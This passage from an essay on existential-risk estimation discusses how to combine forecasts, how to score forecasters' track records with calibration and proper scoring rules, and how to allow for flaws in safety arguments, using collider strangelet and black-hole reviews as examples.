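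Conditional forecasts are simpler to combine, because the reader can supply the weights. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% probability would get 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2% from LEAP's figures for 2050. Someone who gave it 80% would get 4.2%. A reader who thinks the panel underestimated the pace of AI can therefore adjust the headline figure and still use the panel's estimates of the danger at each pace.

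### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared error

Opinions are often not separate pieces of evidence, although they have been counted that way so far. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organizers. A president asks ten advisers whether a raid will succeed, and each says 70%. If all ten have read the same report, the other nine opinions add nothing to the first, and the president should stay at 70%. If each has separate information pointing to success, the president should be more confident than any of them. In the extreme case that all ten started from 50% and their evidence is entirely independent, the combined probability is above 99.9%.

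Forecasters sometimes "extremize" a group's average by moving it further from 50%, which Tetlock found improved accuracy in geopolitical tournaments. Doing this for existential risk is risky because the right direction depends on where people started. For example, three experts might each say 3% based on independent evidence. If they all started from 50%, each has found strong evidence against a catastrophe, and combining their evidence lowers the probability to about 0.003%. If they started from 0.1%, each has found strong evidence for a catastrophe, and combining it raises the probability to about 97%. Nobody knows the natural starting point for an event without precedent, and the experts' evidence is far from independent anyway, so it seems wiser to leave the average alone.

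Averaging does reduce the errors that people make separately. Write each forecaster's log-odds as

t + b + e,

where t is what the evidence supports, b is an error that the whole group shares, and e is the forecaster's own error. In the average of a large group the separate errors largely cancel, leaving t + b. If the evidence supports 0.5% and something leads everyone to triple the odds, the average of a thousand forecasters will be close to 1.5%, and their agreement will make that number look solid. Partial overlap does nearly as much harm. When the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the average of n of them is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasters. With r at 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth about two.

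The existing estimates show several signs of overlap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is centrally concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, as one would expect if a general sense of how dangerous the world is influenced all three. The background material on AI that participants received listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. None of this shows that the experts' estimates were too high. Superforecasters have habits in common too, and if one of these is expecting the world to go on much as before, it would make all their estimates too low on the same questions.

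The four models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) come from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AIRO, each model does its own research on the web, where it may well find the medians from LEAP and the tournament. A reader who averaged all three sources would then count some of the same opinions twice.

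## Checking forecasters' track records

Comparing forecasts with what happened may reveal a mistake that everyone in a group shares, even when comparing their opinions would not. A reader choosing between the AI specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI will therefore want to know whose past forecasts were more accurate. Researchers have studied the track records of political experts, physicists, weather forecasters and, more recently, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. These records provide a good deal of evidence about overconfidence in general but much less about small probabilities. Some critics argue that no track record could show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

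### How to grade a record

The simplest tool is a calibration curve. A person's forecasts are grouped by stated probability, and the frequency of the events in each group is plotted against that probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but fall below it at high probabilities and above it at low ones if she is overconfident.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. The imaginary forecaster who gave each of a hundred asteroids a 1% probability of impact was perfectly calibrated, but she could not tell which of them was dangerous. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, call the skill she lacked resolution. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and the common ones reward calibration and resolution together.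 Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(the probability she gave to what happened),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A lower score is better on both.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 90%, and seven of them happen. Her mean Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25. The table compares this with what she would have scored by saying 70% or 50% each time.

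| Probability stated for all ten events | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

She knew something, since most of the events did happen. But she was so overconfident that she scored no better on the Brier score than someone who says 50% to everything, and worse on the logarithmic score.

Both rules are what Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, call proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. With the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the chance of the event is q and she states p, her expected score is

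q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q.

The two rules score small probabilities very differently. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance and someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. Someone who gave it a probability of 0 gets an infinite logarithmic score, and her average stays infinite however good her later forecasts are.

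A fair record must also include the occasions when nothing happened. Newspapers tend to look for good forecasters after a disaster, as they did after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Lerch and colleagues simulated the effect of this with two imaginary forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information, while the other added a large constant to every forecast and so always predicted extremes. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But when they counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Counting only catastrophes therefore favors forecasters who always predict them. Choosing cases by the forecast, such as all the times a person said 1%, does not have this effect.

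Hindsight similarly distorts informal judgments. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge for blockages that could cause a flood. Of the people told only what the city knew beforehand, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57% thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Telling people to avoid hindsight bias made no difference.

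### From general knowledge to physics

In a common type of experiment, people state ranges for quantities that the experimenter can look up. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that when experts and lay people give ranges they are 98% sure of, typically 20% to 45% of the true values fall outside those ranges, instead of the expected 2%. People also give ranges that are too narrow in their own professions. *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* (Moore) describes a study in which three researchers asked the chief financial officers of American companies for ranges they were 80% sure would contain stock market returns. The returns fell inside those ranges less than a third of the time.

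Physicists have also been overconfident, even though they attach an error bar to every measurement and know that others will repeat it. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. They counted how often a new result lay more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, using the uncertainty reported with the old result. This should happen about 2% of the time if the error bars are accurate, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the actual figure as between about 10% and 40%.

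Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, recall that Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron turned out 15 years later to be off by three standard deviations, because he had relied on a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. This is a very ordinary kind of argument failure, since that figure would have made his result wrong however careful his own measurements were. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well until 1973, but more accurate ones since then have differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 also agreed with one another, but *Escape from Zanzibar* puts their value 17 kilometres per second below today's.

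Forecasts of social trends have been more overconfident than physical measurements. An error of more than two standard deviations should occur about 5% of the time. The curves that Hammitt and Shlyakhter fit to past errors imply about 25% for physical measurements and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use. Their evidence includes nearly 400 projections of American energy demand in 1990. The projections from 1987 were generally closer to the truth than those from 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the errors were as large as before relative to the stated uncertainty.

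Weather forecasters, the well-known exception, give well-calibrated probabilities of rain. Hammitt and Shlyakhter point out that these forecasters predict many similar events and soon learn the results. Feedback may not fully explain their calibration, since physicians were reasonably calibrated about their patients' survival without routinely giving numbers. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that unless experts state their confidence explicitly and somebody checks it, nobody can know whether they resemble the weather forecasters or the political experts Philip Tetlock studied.

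### Political forecasts, with and without practice

Tetlock's study ran from 1984 to 2003. According to PanAm Post's *Why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019), he recruited 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts, who made roughly 28,000 predictions on questions such as whether a coup would oust Gorbachev. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock scored them on calibration and discrimination, which is much the same as resolution.

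*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events Tetlock's experts considered impossible or nearly impossible did happen, while more than a quarter of those they considered sure things did not. Many of the experts described their worst misses as near misses. Moore and colleagues add that people forecasting outside their own field did no worse than the specialists. But they note that Tetlock's experts worked under poor conditions, with no reward for accuracy, no training in probability, little practice and no prompt feedback.

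IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a later tournament that supplied these things. Tetlock co-led the winning team. Moore and colleagues analysed three years of that team's data: 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions about world events, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked, and saw their Brier scores on a public ranking. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and randomly chose some to receive an hour of training that included a warning about overconfidence.

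On average, the forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely a probability of 65.4%, and were right 63.3% of the time. This gap of about 2 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3%) compares with 9 points in an earlier review of the research. The gap was 4.3 points for people working alone without training, 2.0 for those working alone with training, and 0.7 for trained teams. Training narrowed the gap mainly by making people less confident, and teamwork mostly by making them more accurate. Self-rated expertise on the question had little to do with accuracy or calibration.

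The most confident forecasts were the worst calibrated. When people said they were 95% sure, they were right 90% of the time. When they said they were certain, which they did in 7.8% of forecasts, they were right only 84% of the time. The logarithmic score would have given an infinite penalty to everyone who was certain and wrong. Under the Brier score, saying 100% instead of 84% added only (1 − 0.84)², or about 0.026, to the average penalty per forecast.

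The results of IARPA's forecasting tournament are good evidence that practised people can be well calibrated about events some months away. They are much weaker evidence of calibration about rare events, because IARPA avoided questions whose answers it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely. The superforecasters earned their name in this tournament. Their record is a reason to trust them when they say 30%, but it hardly tests whether events to which they give a 0.38% chance happen about four times in a thousand.

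### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament so far

By the middle of 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes how the participants did. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
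|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For each row, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly the outcome favours the experts. The four ratios lie between about 2 and 4. Multiplied together, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent. But one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, probably largely explains all four. Treated as a single observation, they favour the experts by something like 3 to 1, which is useful but weak evidence.

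In green technology, by contrast, both groups expected faster progress than occurred, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which in these years made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

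Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat the trivial methods of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions favour the trivial methods and limit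 what their success can teach us about extinction, because always predicting no change would be correct about human extinction until it happened.

The institute also divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to questions about 2100. Or the 38 questions, many closely related, may be too few to distinguish skill from luck, which would push any correlation towards zero even if skill did carry over. Either way, nobody can currently use these scores to decide between 3% and 0.38%.

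More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it also hopes to identify the most accurate members of its newer panel, LEAP, and see what they believe about other topics.

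### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates rare risks?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that better records would not help. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that A's record is no reason to prefer A's number, because A may be slightly better on everyday events and still overestimate rare ones by a factor of thousands. They write that "no scoring rule adequately penalizes" this kind of mistake.

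Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. They say each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better average score.

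If e is G's floor of 0.01, F and G differ only on the one in a hundred questions with a true probability below e. Averaged over all questions, F's expected advantage is about e²/4, or 0.000025, on the logarithmic score and e³/3, or 0.00000033, on the Brier score. Luck moves each score by far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a score at about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the advantage, so it grows as 1/e⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score. With e at 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹². Their result is correct for the situation they describe and, if anything, too low, because including the constants they left out gives about two billion and two trillion.

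This situation is odd, though, because F and G forecast different sets of events. Nearly all the luck then comes from questions on which the two would have agreed. If they answered the same questions, they would get the same score whenever both said 30%, whatever happened, so that luck would cancel. Economists compare forecasts in this way with the Diebold–Mariano test, which Lerch and colleagues describe. It takes the difference between the two scores on each question and checks whether the average difference is large compared with how much the differences vary.

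For F and G on the same questions, the difference in logarithmic score has a mean of about e²/4 and a variance of about e²/4 as well. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the average difference has to be about 1.645 of its standard deviations above zero. The number of questions needed is therefore

1.645² × (e²/4) / (e²/4)² = 10.8 / e² ≈ 108,000.

With the Brier score, the mean is e³/3 and the variance is about e⁴/3, which gives 8.1/e², or about 81,000. The Brier score no longer does worse, because the noise has shrunk along with the advantage.

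Most of these questions still don't help to tell F and G apart, since the two give the same answer to 99 in 100 of them. It would be better to use only events with a true probability under 1%. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but in this example we can select the questions on which G said 1%, and selecting by forecast is legitimate. This divides the number of questions needed by a hundred.

| Which questions F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
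|---|---|---|
| Different questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 10⁸ | About 10¹² |
| The same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same questions, true probabilities under 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

A thousand questions is a lot, but G exaggerates only by a factor of two: when G says 1%, the true probability averages 0.5%. Far fewer questions are needed to detect an estimate of 1% for events with a chance of one in a million. If events really happened at a rate of 1%, the probability that none of 300 independent ones would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, whereas at one in a million it is almost certain that none would. If none happened, the evidence would therefore favour the lower figure by about 20 to 1, and 600 questions with the same result would favour it by about 400 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 against a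 rate of 0.38% would take about 790 questions.

Track records can thus reveal overestimates of rare risks, and some have. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people severely overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. The researchers could tell by comparing the answers with mortality statistics. Much lower probabilities are harder to check. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score. To check that events someone calls one in a million don't happen more often than that, one would need about three million such forecasts.

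Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. If a rare event happens, a forecaster who gave it one in a million scores 9.2 points worse than one who gave it 1%, and she needs more than 900 questions without an event to make up the difference. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure should state the upper end of her range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that under a proper scoring rule, she gets the best expected score by stating the mean. If she thinks 10% and 0.1% are equally likely to be right, that is 5.05%. They still object that the median of her range might better describe her "true belief". The mean is more useful to someone who has to act on the number, because it allows for the possibility that the danger is large.

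### Finding comparable questions

Finding the 300 questions is the harder problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that judging a forecaster requires one too. They imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record would not persuade anybody, because predicting elections has so little in common with predicting an alien landing. They think extinction from AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have a record on.

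Repeating the same question does not solve this. A person who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance each year adds one question a year to her record, so she would need three centuries to reach 300. If she expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet, her estimates for the early years will be much lower, and those years will provide very little evidence about her accuracy. She also cannot reach 300 quickly by asking about many kinds of AI accident in the same year, because a single advance or safety measure could affect them all.

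Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so it can be used without waiting for outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. For AI risk, they worry that people will now start from the 2022 tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly. The method also doesn't supply the outcomes needed to check the forecasts' accuracy.

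One could instead collect unlikely events from many fields, such as a reactor accident, the use of a nuclear weapon, a laboratory leak that causes an epidemic, or an AI failure that kills fifty people. Over some years that could yield several hundred fairly independent questions, enough to show whether events to which a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. A reader would still have to assume that the forecaster makes the same sort of error about extinction from AI as about reactors. That assumption is not safe even within a single field, because a forecast can pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extreme events, according to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025).

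Comparisons between forecasters have a similar weakness when the forecasters answer different questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability. *The copier line* reports that Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the IARPA tournament, objected that the human scores all came from one round in July 2024. When people and models answer at different times, their scores may differ partly because one group had harder questions.

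Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust any of the tournament's estimates, we should trust the superforecasters', because earlier research found that domain experts were worse at forecasting. The 2025 results weaken that argument, since the two groups did equally well overall and the experts did better on AI. But the results don't justify trusting the experts instead, because forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-range risk.

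Comparability is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say of reference classes, and some parts of an estimate are easier to check than others. An estimate of extinction from AI depends on how fast AI improves, how companies and governments respond, and how dangerous a very capable system would be. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of how well someone will predict later ones, so the four AI results are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about speed. A reader might then give more weight to LEAP's rapid scenario, where the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, and less to its slow one, where it is 1%. But no forecaster yet has a record on anything close to the chance of catastrophe in a world of rapid progress, so the 5% figure itself can't yet be checked this way.

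## Allowing for a flaw in the argument

We can test a forecaster's judgment only against outcomes, but some risk estimates come from a written argument, which other people can check line by line before anything happens. Physicists have written several such arguments about particle colliders, including one that the risk of destroying the Earth is below two in a billion per year. But nobody can be that sure that a long scientific argument contains no mistake. Ord and colleagues worked out how this doubt should affect what a reader of such an argument believes.

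### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the proposition that the report's argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The reader wants P(X), and by the ordinary rules of probability

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

This is the same kind of average that gave 5.05% for the reader undecided between two accounts of a danger, except that one of the accounts is now that the argument is wrong.

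Suppose the argument looks very solid, and the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. She also thinks that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again 1 in 1,000. Her credence should be

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. A more precise calculation within the same argument would hardly help, since lowering the report's estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would reduce her total by only 0.1%. Even a report that calls the catastrophe impossible leaves her with about one in a million, because it only sets P(X|A) to zero.

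### Theory, model and calculation

P(not A) is easier to think about in parts. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that says which bodies to include and where they are, and a calculation of what the model implies. Ord and colleagues therefore write

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" is weaker than "true": Newton's mechanics is not strictly true, but it is good enough for most asteroids. The model's probability depends on the theory's because a bad theory tends to produce bad models, whereas people make slips in arithmetic whatever theory they use. Someone who gives the theory 99.9%, the model 99% and the calculations 99% should be 97.9% confident in the argument, and should look for mistakes in the model and the calculations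 first.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because of the theory behind it. He calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool to its present temperature and got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, but a geologist who left it out today would be making a modelling error.

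The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is an example of model failure. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The bomb would have released the same energy if the model had included the lithium-7 reactions, but the omission led the people in charge to expect a much smaller explosion.

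Calculations also fail through simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they give the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time they administer a drug. Ord and colleagues infer that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable for risk analysts, who have more time to check their work.

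Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but the rate estimated from a statistical model would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) gives this as mistakes in one in ten articles, which is a different quantity because an article can report many results.

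None of these rates is exactly P(not A). Retractions include fraud and leave out errors that nobody notices, and a rounding mistake in one statistic may not affect a paper's conclusion. Physicists may also be more careful than the average author. The figures are good evidence that the chance of a flaw in a published argument is far higher than one in a billion, but they don't support a precise estimate.

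Repeated checks don't guarantee much if the checkers think alike. In 2007 a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle collider near Geneva, exploded during a test. According to Johnson, the director of the laboratory that built the magnet said his engineers had missed a "very simple balance of forces" in the design and again in four separate reviews.

### The strange-matter argument

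The danger from strangelets, hypothetical lumps of strange matter that might convert a planet into more strange matter, became a public issue in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The usual reassurance was that the Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space.

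Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this reasoning. If a cosmic ray hit the Moon and created a strangelet, the strangelet would move off at nearly the speed of light, and the next nucleus in its path would probably break it up. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be almost at rest and survive. Dar and his colleagues therefore considered natural head-on collisions, which happen on the rare occasions when two cosmic rays meet in open space.

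They estimated how often heavy nuclei meet in this way and how many slow strangelets would have built up over ten billion years. These would have drifted with the surrounding gas until it collapsed into stars. A star that contained one would turn into strange matter and release about as much energy as a supernova, or more. Since a galaxy has only about five supernovae per thousand years, the probability of making a dangerous strangelet can't be more than about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

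Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the probability of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly limit. Even the chance of error in a single step would be far larger than that limit.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's own safety review, that strangelets might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but still decay eventually. Those made in space would then disappear long before they reached a star, while one made at RHIC could do damage before it decayed, so the limit "evaporates". But they also stress that this flaw does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. They relied mainly on theoretical reasons to think that no collision would produce one.

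Their review also had a flaw. Kent reports that the first version described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and that they withdrew the phrase after he objected. He later guessed at the cause. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the probability of its surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. But if the probability of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and it would have survived with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is almost no evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. This mistake does not fit easily under theory, model or calculation, because it concerns what the final number means. Kent also mistakenly doubled one of the limits he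 quoted. He corrected it twelve years later, and the correction did not affect his conclusions.

### When survival is no evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a different weakness in arguments from survival, which is that observers can only find themselves on a planet that still exists. Even if a typical planet lasted only 10,000 years before a cosmic disaster destroyed it, the few observers left would look back on a long history without one. So the Earth's four billion years of life can't show that such disasters are rare.

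This observation selection effect matters most for vacuum decay. Physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, and that a violent enough collision could start a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The RHIC review noted that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened close enough to affect us, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC, and put the risk below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But nobody could have survived to record a bubble that reached us, so its absence can't count as evidence in the ordinary way.

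The Moon and the other planets are better evidence, because they could have been destroyed without killing us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter. For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles often wiped out whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth's late formation implies, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters are at least 1.1 billion years apart on average. They argued that natural collisions of the relevant kinds outnumber those in accelerators by at least a thousand to one, so the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² a year.

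Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* disputes this correction on the grounds that the calculation lets a catastrophe strike a planet before the planet exists, which strangelets and asteroids can't do. If planets are at risk only once they have formed, then planets that formed early and planets that formed late are equally likely to survive their first 4.6 billion years, and the risk can't be inferred from the date of formation. The objection largely doesn't apply to vacuum decay, since a bubble also destroys the places where planets would later have formed. Kent adds that under the RHIC review's most cautious assumptions the ratio is ten to one instead of a thousand to one, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

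Ord and colleagues emphasize that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone pointed out the selection effect. This is a fair warning about P(not A), but they overstate it a little by treating the effect as a flaw in the whole safety case, much of which rested on the Moon's survival and on theory.

### Layers against black holes

The argument that colliders posed no risk from black holes changed even more often. Johnson recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions in which gravity is strong at short distances. In 2003 a CERN group replied that tiny black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned whether the theory was right, and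 CERN commissioned new work.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) provided the new analysis in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. At each stage, they asked what would follow if the previous argument failed.

They first argue that a black hole would decay. Besides the evidence for Hawking radiation, they cite the more general principle of quantum mechanics that if colliding quarks can form a black hole, the black hole can turn back into such particles. It should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

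Even if such black holes were stable, most would start out charged, because the quarks that form them carry electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects, and ordinary electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth and the Sun. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, so billions of stable, charged black holes would have collected in the Earth without doing any visible harm.

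This argument doesn't cover black holes that are both stable and neutral. Those made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, but some made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Their growth would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional to its familiar form. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have produced similar black holes in white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them, and the black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at any possible distance.

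Independent arguments shrink the error term quickly. If three arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1%. But a 1% chance of a single mistake that ruins all three would raise this to about 1.1%. Kent warned in the strangelet case that astronomical evidence and theoretical arguments are not fully independent, because one needs theory to interpret the evidence.

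In the black-hole case, one connection between the arguments makes them stronger. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process much like Hawking radiation. Ellis and colleagues note that if the radiation did not occur, the discharge probably would not either. The black holes would then stay charged, and the argument from cosmic rays would apply. For a dangerous black hole to exist, Hawking radiation would have to fail while the discharge, or some substitute for it, still occurred.

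People who argue that there is a danger also make mistakes. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, described black holes that the astronomical evidence would not rule out and that would emit harmful radiation at a power of up to 10¹⁶ watts. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that his assumptions imply a power of about a tenth of a microwatt. He had used the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and radius at sizes where it does not hold, which made his figure too large by a factor of 10²³.

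Both sides may find what they expect. Four of the five people who wrote the LHC's safety review worked in CERN's theory division, and Johnson quotes one of them, John Ellis, as calling such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Ord and colleagues recommend setting up a second team whose job is to show there is a danger, and having the two teams criticize each other in turn. That should catch biased modelling better than another review by like-minded colleagues.

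### How small the error term would have to be

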